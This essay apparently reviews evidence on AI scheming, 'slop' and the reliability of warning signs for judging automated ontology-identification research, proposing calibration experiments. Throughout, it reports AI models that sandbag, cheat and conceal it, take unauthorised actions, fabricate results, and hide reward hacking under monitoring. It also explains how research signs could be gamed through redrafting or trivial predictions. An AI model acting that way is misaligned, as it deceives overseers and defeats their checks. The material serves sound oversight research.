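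Summerfield and colleagues complain of anecdotes, missing control conditions and vague theories. In one widely cited experiment on sandbagging, the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. A model that resists shutdown may have conflicting instructions, and Summerfield and colleagues suggest checking whether it would waver as much over which dessert to recommend. They don't deny that AI systems might scheme, and they accept some findings, such as that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of chess games.

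Gupta and colleagues made a similar case in 2026. They list four possible sources of the same suspicious behaviour: ambiguous instructions, role-play, a learned habit of finishing the task, and a real internal goal. They also audited a deception benchmark whose labels reportedly matched human judgement 97.1% of the time, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive.

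Newer experiments try to separate these questions. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests whether agents scheme of their own accord separately from whether they can scheme successfully with guidance, although it uses older models, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study, gives models a goal that conflicts with their task and plants opportunities to pursue it in four real codebases. Having a goal mattered more than which goal it was, and even a goal of promoting mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming. This is decent evidence that a model with a conflicting goal will often act on it, but not that models acquire such goals by themselves, because the experimenters supplied them.

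The tests by Souly and colleagues come closest to the situation of an automated ontology researcher. They gave four models from 2025 simulated jobs as research assistants in an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. An AI grader, given notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in each task, flagged a small share of the runs. People read some of the flagged runs and judged all the ones they read to be false alarms, mainly because the models had reasonable justifications for choices that weren't the best. Souly and colleagues couldn't completely rule out sabotage, but their best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the task.

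This is some evidence against the first premise, at least for those models. It also shows how hard the judgement is, since a saboteur would try to have a reasonable justification for a poor choice. The reviewers could at least compare the work with a description of good work, which reviewers of an ontology theory would not have. Souly and colleagues add that a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it. Even without a reasoning step, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases.

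There is much less doubt that models cheat and conceal it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) describes a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (The Straits Times) covers a Reuters review that found at least 20 studies since 2025 of deception and similar behaviour in agents built on Chinese models. Most of the cases came from controlled experiments, many designed to expose failures. In one, agents that couldn't complete a task simulated the results and fabricated files.

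Given these cases, we shouldn't assume that an automated researcher will be honest about its failures. But a model may cheat on a test simply to pass it, and Bowkis and colleagues don't count isolated cheating as scheming. The boundary isn't sharp, because a system that consistently and covertly worked to get its theories approved, whether or not they were true, would arguably meet their definition. It would also satisfy the first premise, even if approval was all it wanted.

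### Plausible but wrong work

John Wentworth thinks the greater danger is "slop", meaning work that "looks fine at first glance" but is wrong. In passages that Demski quotes, Wentworth imagines a company that builds an AI system capable of greatly speeding up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The system produces slop, but the researchers have experience only with weaker systems and can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so they miss the error and conclude that they have solved the problem. They then let the system improve itself, and by the time anyone discovers the mistake, it is too late. Demski finds it plausible that catastrophe would typically come from slop rather than scheming.

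This account fits ontology identification well. It requires a missing test and people willing to act, but no hidden objective or deliberate prediction of what reviewers will accept. Bowkis and colleagues likewise set sabotage aside and argue that automated alignment research could fail without it. As long as the evidence for hidden objectives remains weak, it seems reasonable to expect more false theories from failures of this kind than from scheming.

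A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI system that produces slop doesn't work very well, so its ideas for improving itself should also be slop and it would never become dangerous. Demski replied that people can quickly test the immediate effects of proposed improvements and discard those that fail, but can't quickly test long-term effects. In the vault, for example, developers would soon see whether a change made the predictor more accurate, but might not notice for years that a theory of the diamond was false.

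The same commenter argued that it hardly matters whether AI systems fail to solve alignment because they produce slop, scheme or answer "I don't know", since people would build superintelligence anyway. Demski thinks an honest "I don't know" would be much better than a convincing wrong answer, but he accepts that this depends on companies caring whether their own AI system considers it safe to proceed.

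Demski's experience was with models such as Claude 3.5 and o1. AI systems have since produced many computer-checkable proofs, so his complaint about mathematics is partly out of date. It could still apply to claims that no proof checker can settle.

The two dangers can also combine. Demski describes a case in which an AI system convinces people to adopt sloppy safety measures, and they keep scaling up until they produce a more powerful system that schemes. A mistaken theory of ontology identification could contribute to this if people relied on it to find hidden objectives.

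Even if slop is more likely, scheming could do more harm per false theory. An honest mistake about the diamond causes a loss only if the vault's owners happen to consider a plan for which the true and false theories give different answers, but a schemer could propose such a plan itself.

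## How reliable are the signs, and how could they be measured?

A careful schemer could avoid showing the four signs, and they could also appear in research that is going well. A false alarm would be harmful if it led people to drop a correct theory of the SmartVault's diamond. Nobody seems to have measured how often the signs appear in failing or healthy research. The evidence so far comes from human work on natural abstractions, the history of science, and AI systems doing other tasks. Most proposed ways of measuring the signs have not been tried.

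### A scorecard for natural abstractions

Human work on natural abstractions is the closest match for what an automated ontology researcher would produce, so it makes a good first case.

| Sign | Reasons to mark it present | Reasons to mark it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying frameworks | Condensation and other accounts exist alongside natural latents | Wentworth mostly replaced his own definitions instead of adding rivals |
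| Shifting definitions | The central definition changed four times, and defenders interpret the hypothesis differently | Wentworth made the changes openly and argued that earlier abstractions carried over |
| Claims without predictions | Defenders can excuse most mismatches between systems | Wentworth named observations that would count against him |
| Persuasiveness ahead of evidence | Wentworth called one claim "basically proven" when it wasn't | He later conceded this, and several critics were never persuaded |

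Many of these entries are matters of judgement. Shallow Review lists causal abstractions, feature universality and the Platonic representation hypothesis as related topics. A reviewer could count these as rival frameworks or as separate subjects. If defenders blame a missing concept of blue on a black-and-white camera, as in *Abstractions are not Natural*, reviewers might disagree about whether that is an excuse or common sense.

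Recent work is just as hard to score. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly update, John Wentworth writes that his main focus moved away from natural latents that year. He thinks they are arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, but he doesn't yet know what the next one will look like. For a gas, the theory may identify which quantities belong in a high-level description, such as energy and volume, but it doesn't supply the laws that relate them. A commenter who hadn't followed the work closely since mid-2024 accused him of going straight from a few examples to a general theory, a mistake Francis Bacon saw in Aristotle's followers. A change of focus is a healthy sign if the earlier work was finished and a bad sign if nobody had tested its last claim, but an outsider may not be able to tell which has happened.

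Depending on how strictly they judge, reviewers of the natural abstractions programme could find none of the four signs clearly present or all four partly present. Even if they agreed that several were present, the programme might be failing, or the signs might be common in young fields. We can't tell which, because nobody knows yet whether the theory is right. Researchers therefore need to test the signs on programmes with known outcomes, and to have several people score each programme separately, because a sign that reviewers can't agree on won't predict much.

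### A theory that looked untestable for a century

Atomic theory is a case where we do know the outcome. John Dalton proposed in the early 1800s that each element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight. Chemists couldn't detect individual atoms, and for decades they disagreed about the weights, so some wrote water as HO and others as H₂O. In 1861, August Kekulé's textbook listed 19 proposed formulas for acetic acid. Chemists also used "atom", "molecule" and "equivalent" inconsistently, and an international congress met at Karlsruhe in 1860 largely to sort this out. Late in the century, Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald still regarded atoms as at best a convenient fiction.

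In 1905, Albert Einstein calculated how far collisions with molecules should move a tiny particle floating in water. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across should typically drift about six thousandths of a millimetre in a minute, and twice as far in four minutes. Jean Perrin's measurements, which he began publishing in 1908, agreed with the theory, and Ostwald soon accepted that atoms exist.

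A reviewer of atomic theory in 1860 could have found competing frameworks, shifting definitions and a central claim that nobody could test directly, but rejecting the theory on those grounds would have been a mistake. This example shows that false alarms happen but not how common they are, because people remember atomic theory better than untestable theories that led nowhere. Atomic theory also helped chemists organise their knowledge of how elements combine, long before Perrin. A reviewer who finds several signs in a theory of the diamond could ask whether it is useful in a similar way, even though nobody has tested it yet.

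### How much one sign should change a reviewer's mind

The value of a sign depends on how often it appears in both failing and healthy research programmes. Suppose that 20% of programmes are failing, and that a sign appears in 80% of the failing ones and 50% of the healthy ones. Out of 100 programmes, 20 are failing and 16 of those show the sign. Of the 80 healthy ones, 40 show it. Seeing the sign therefore raises the probability that a programme is failing from 20% to 16/56, or about 29%.

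Now suppose a programme shows four such signs, and that they are independent, meaning that among failing programmes one sign doesn't make another more likely, and the same is true among healthy ones. Each sign then multiplies the odds of failure by 80/50, or 1.6:

(20/80) × 1.6⁴ ≈ 1.64

Odds of 1.64 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 62%. But if the four signs have one common cause and always appear together, the other three add no evidence beyond the first, and the probability stays at 29%.

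The four signs may well have a common cause, such as a single vague term. If nobody has said exactly what "represents the diamond" means, theorists can easily write many accounts of it, change its meaning without noticing, and avoid predictions. Readers are also less likely to see the theory fail. The signs are probably partly dependent on each other, but nobody knows how much.

A sign is much stronger evidence when its false-alarm rate is low. If a sign appeared in only 10% of healthy programmes instead of 50%, it alone would raise the probability of failure to 67%, more than four independent signs do in the original example. The probability also depends on how common failure is. If half of all programmes were failing, one of the original signs would raise the probability to about 62%.

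AI systems may already be changing these rates. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that combinatorics submissions to arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. AI is clearly contributing to more mathematical work, but METR finds the value of the extra work hard to quantify. Combinatorics is a healthy field, so a sign based on how fast papers accumulate would now give a false positive there.

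In computer security, the number of findings can grow much faster than the number of important ones. METR cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of 2026, when newly listed software vulnerabilities rose 45% on the previous six months, while those known to have been exploited rose only 10%. The gap may shrink, since attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after someone reports it. Reviewers of ontology frameworks can't make a similar comparison, because they can count the frameworks but have no separate count of the ones that turned out to matter.

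### Failures with a clean record

A failing programme may also show no signs. In the illustration, each sign is missing from a fifth of the failing programmes, so if a reviewer checks for one sign and doesn't find it, the probability of failure falls from 20% to 9%. If four signs are all absent, the probability falls below 1% if the signs are independent, but stays at 9% if they share a common cause. A reviewer who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the probability of failure by a factor of about 14.

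A theory can also be precise, stable and wrong. Le Verrier predicted an orbit for Vulcan, a planet that didn't exist. A theory of the vault could be just as precise and still describe the diamond's appearance instead of the diamond itself.

The tests reported in AI-written research may themselves be unreliable. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of open scientific problems for AI agents, warns that a paper can read as sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. It cites a study of coding agents that found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of tasks. A paper with one framework, a fixed definition and a successful prediction would show none of the four signs, even if the agent had invented the data. Reviewers therefore have to rerun the experiments as well as read the paper.

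### What happens when people reward a clean record

The signs might be useful at first but stop working once automated researchers know that reviewers are looking for them. Carlsmith points out that training a system against a detection method is very different from using the method only to check the finished system. In his example, penalising a model for showing bad intentions in its written reasoning hid its reward hacking (cheating to earn a higher score) but didn't remove it.

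Even without training, a system can avoid showing a sign by writing several drafts and submitting a clean one, meaning one without the sign. Suppose each draft of a failing theory has a 20% chance of being clean, each draft of a healthy theory has a 50% chance, and drafts are independent. If the system submits its first draft and that draft is clean, the probability of failure is 9%, as before. But if the system can write up to ten drafts, 89% of failing theories and nearly all healthy ones will produce a clean one to submit. A clean submission then lowers the probability of failure only from 20% to 18%. Reviewers would need to see the discarded drafts, or at least know how many there were.

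Researchers could game each of these signs. A researcher who needs predictions can make trivial ones, for example that the diamond pattern will be active when the camera shows a diamond. If researchers lose marks for changing a definition, they have a reason to keep a bad one. Wentworth and Lorell removed a confusing caveat from their theorems by switching to a stricter kind of natural latent, and they would have lost marks for this under a simple count of changes. A limit on the number of frameworks could lead someone to merge ten precise, testable ones into the unfalsifiable claim that the diamond is "whatever structure supports the predictor's object-level expectations". If reviewers distrust persuasive writing, researchers can adopt a modest tone to persuade them.

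Human researchers respond to incentives like these too, but an AI system in training may receive the reward many thousands of times. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique*, a forum essay on automating research, predicts trouble whenever developers replace a distant goal with a measure they can check quickly. One commenter on the essay had built several systems that optimise a score, and wrote that almost all of them broke or cheated the score function. The commenter spent about a month correcting each system before finding nothing more to fix. The systems had sometimes fooled the commenter for a long time, and the commenter admitted that they might still be doing so. Such faults would be even harder to notice in a theory that nobody can test.

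The safest approach is probably to keep the signs out of training and use them rarely, as a reason to look more closely at a programme. If reviewers put them into a score, they will have to keep checking whether it still predicts failure.

### Measuring the signs on problems with known answers

To estimate how often a sign appears in failing and healthy research, reviewers need examples of both. By a standard calculation, if a sign appeared in 80% of failing programmes and 50% of healthy ones, they would need roughly 40 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If a fifth of programmes fail, they would have to collect about 200 to get 40 failing ones. Human researchers have produced far too few programmes on ontology identification for this. AI systems could produce 200, but programmes from the same model may resemble each other, so they would provide less evidence than 200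 independent ones.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, so that reviewers can look up the answer but the model can't have memorised it. One version would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a finished project and ask it to carry on from there. Using older models would provide more problems, because their training data ends earlier. To calibrate the signs, researchers could have many agents write theories about each problem, score the theories for the signs without looking at the answer, and then check which theories were right.

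Kirgis and colleagues took similar precautions by using questions from unpublished papers and recording twelve co-authors' predictions before the agents started. Giving every agent the same question also helps. *Into the Unknown* notes that when agents choose their own questions, a weak paper could result from a poor idea, poor execution or both.

One suitable question is whether the theorem about stochastic and deterministic natural latents is true. It had no valid proof between October 2025 and August 2026. A model whose training data ends in that period could try to settle it, and reviewers could compare its work with Lorell's proof. But the answer is available only because a proof could settle the question, and the signs might work differently in research that nobody can settle. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, makes the related point that tests based on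 withheld results are good evidence that an agent can rediscover what people have already found, but are only retrospective.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose tasks that experts can judge but novices can't. Novices would score AI-written theories with and without a list of the signs, and experts would supply the right answers. If the list brought the novices' scores closer to the experts' answers, that would be direct evidence that the signs help people who can't check the work themselves, as nobody can in ontology identification.

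For conceptual questions, expert ratings can partly replace known answers. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, AI safety and other subjects. Human experts rated how central, strong, correct and clear each critique was. The premise is that people can often agree on whether an argument is good even if they disagree about its conclusion. One of the paper's examples of a conceptual question is whether a formal definition faithfully represents an intuitive concept, which is close to the question about the vault.

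In another example, someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because the premise only reports what someone believes, though it sounds plausible. The three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critique locates the hidden moral claim in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. The raters scored that critique between 0.95 and 1.

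These ratings are an imperfect standard for testing AI judges. One person rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and Cooper and colleagues warn that an AI judge could score well by recognising the style of the weak, AI-written ones. *DeepFact* (2026), which studies fact-checking of AI-written research reports, argues that benchmarks too often treat expert judgement as infallible, and it inserts hidden test items to monitor how well the experts do. Reviews of ontology theories could do the same by including theories already known to be faulty.

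To create those faulty theories, researchers could adapt one of Bowkis and colleagues' proposals, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another tries to find them with AI help. The researchers then record which errors the second team missed. In the vault example, the planted flaw could be a term that refers to the diamond itself in one section and to its appearance in the next. This would measure whether reviewers can spot a shifting definition that is known to be there. But people will mostly plant flaws they can think of, and AI systems may make different ones.

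An experiment with a simulated vault would combine several of these ideas. Developers would train a predictor on footage from a simulation that records where the diamond is, and automated researchers would propose theories of the predictor without seeing that record. Reviewers would score each theory for the signs, then check against the record which theories track the real diamond even when the footage is misleading. Researchers could repeat this with different buildings, cameras and objects until they had hundreds of theories with known outcomes. The predictor would be much simpler than the one people worry about, but this seems the most promising experiment because researchers would be asking the same question about both.

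In all of these experiments, researchers should register their predictions before testing. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes Popper, a system that automatically designs and runs statistical tests aimed at refuting a hypothesis. These tests check a theory's predictions but may not show whether the predictions matter, since a trivial prediction would survive too. Reviewers should therefore also record the probability that each theory will fail. If they gave every theory with four signs a 62% chance of failure and only 30% of those theories failed, they would know that they had treated related signs as independent or started from the wrong rates.

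### Compressing a hundred papers into three

Bowkis and colleagues' idea of condensing a body of papers could also serve as a measurement. If an agent condensed 100 papers into three new ones, for example, the score would be how many of the original conclusions a second agent could predict from those three. Developers could then train the first agent to raise that score. Choosing three existing papers would be simpler, but people would have to trust the agent's judgement about which ones mattered.

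The score could help detect the first warning sign. If three papers let the second agent predict what 100 frameworks conclude, many of those frameworks are probably variations on the same idea. But the agent may guess many of the conclusions without the papers, especially if the same model wrote the originals. Researchers would have to test it without them too, and count only the improvement. If it got 70 conclusions right without the papers and 90 with them, the compression would account for 20.

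A high score would show that the papers fit together, not that they are true. In the 1870s, most physicists who wrote about light assumed that an aether carried it. A short treatise on the aether would have predicted their papers' conclusions well. An account of Einstein's theory of relativity, which needs no aether, would have scored worse because it contradicts those papers. Training an agent to raise the score would therefore favour whatever most of the papers assume.

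The score could also hide an important exception. Suppose 99 papers conclude that a pattern represents the diamond, and one reports that the pattern stays the same when someone removes the diamond and covers the lens with a photograph. Leaving out that result lowers the score by only one point in 100, although it is the only result that refutes the theory. A low score is also ambiguous, since the papers might contradict each other or report many unrelated facts.

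The proposal would be a better test of truth if the second agent also had to predict experiments that nobody had run. A set of papers that treated the diamond and its appearance as the same thing would then lose points on any photograph test. But this works only where researchers know how to stage a test, so the compression could still be wrong about plans that nobody understands.

### Could automated experiments improve conceptual research?

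Carlsmith bases his optimism on the observation that people are fairly good at judging experimental science. He expects them to be able to automate experimental alignment research about as well as biology or physics. Experiments on AI models may even be easier than most, because researchers can inspect the models directly and run tests at computer speed. Once automated, AI systems could do a huge amount of this experimental research to find better ways of judging conceptual research. He doesn't think this is circular, since people don't have to make major advances in physics to build an AI system that can do physics.

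Much of this work would test scalable oversight, the use of AI systems to help people judge other AI systems' work. For example, researchers could have one system argue for a true answer and another for a false one, and see which rules of debate lead an uninformed judge to the truth. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from a capable model's training data, and see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach the same results. For conceptual work, they could write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice the flaws, and measure which methods help those people notice them.

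Researchers could also study how AI systems behave as tasks get harder. If people can judge physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, researchers can train a system on the first level and test it on the second, which gives some evidence of how it will do on the third. They could test the signs in the same way, developing them on theories of small networks and then trying them on theories of larger ones.

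Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could judge new string theory, even if someone split the task into small parts and AI systems debated the difficult points. He also admits that oversight experiments are harder to run in philosophy and similar fields, where researchers have fewer agreed answers to compare with. A scheming system could also deliberately behave differently on the tasks that people can judge.

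Bowkis and colleagues doubt that success on checkable tasks will carry over to the tasks that matter. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may become very good at predicting the wrong thing. And developers can't directly measure whether the training carried over if nobody can judge the experiments the agent designs. Bowkis and colleagues accept that AI systems already do well on some tasks without clear criteria, such as writing, but people can judge writing fairly reliably, so this isn't much evidence about tasks where human judgement fails.

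Cooper and colleagues found some support for this doubt. They compared versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning has brought large gains in mathematics and coding, but it didn't reliably help the models judge philosophical critiques, and most of the differences were small. Their best guess is that developers train it mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the benefit doesn't extend to conceptual questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may no longer hold, but both sides of the argument need measurements like this.

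Carlsmith answers a related objection by arguing that experience often supports predictions about cases nobody has tested. Before he ever hands his friend Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him with it. That seems right, but we know a lot about how people like Bob behave when they hold knives, and we have no comparable record of theories about unfamiliar ontologies. Researchers can calibrate the signs only at levels where someone knows where the diamond is, but they need the signs at a level where nobody does.

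*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that this difficulty is less unusual than it looks. A developer can't train a system on whether its research cures Alzheimer's disease, because the answer takes too long to arrive. String theorists and pure mathematicians may follow each other into useless specialities, and neuroscientists have plenty of data but complain about a lack of theory. The essay holds that only the final goal of AI safety, safely building superintelligence, is unusually hard to verify, and that technical correctness and usefulness to other researchers are no harder to judge than in other fields. AI companies will want automated researchers in all these fields, so they have a strong commercial reason to solve the shared problems. The author is only slightly more hopeful as a result, and still thinks the companies could fail to solve them in time.

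That work should also help ontology identification, because reviewers of theories about the vault could use better ways to catch fabricated data, hidden assumptions and shifting definitions in biology. But in most other fields, researchers eventually learn whether they were right. If a drug for Alzheimer's looks promising for the wrong reasons, a clinical trial can show that it doesn't work, and researchers can go back to see which early signs were misleading. If a theory tracks the diamond's appearance instead of the diamond, the error may never be discovered, because the owners would still see a diamond after a thief had taken it.
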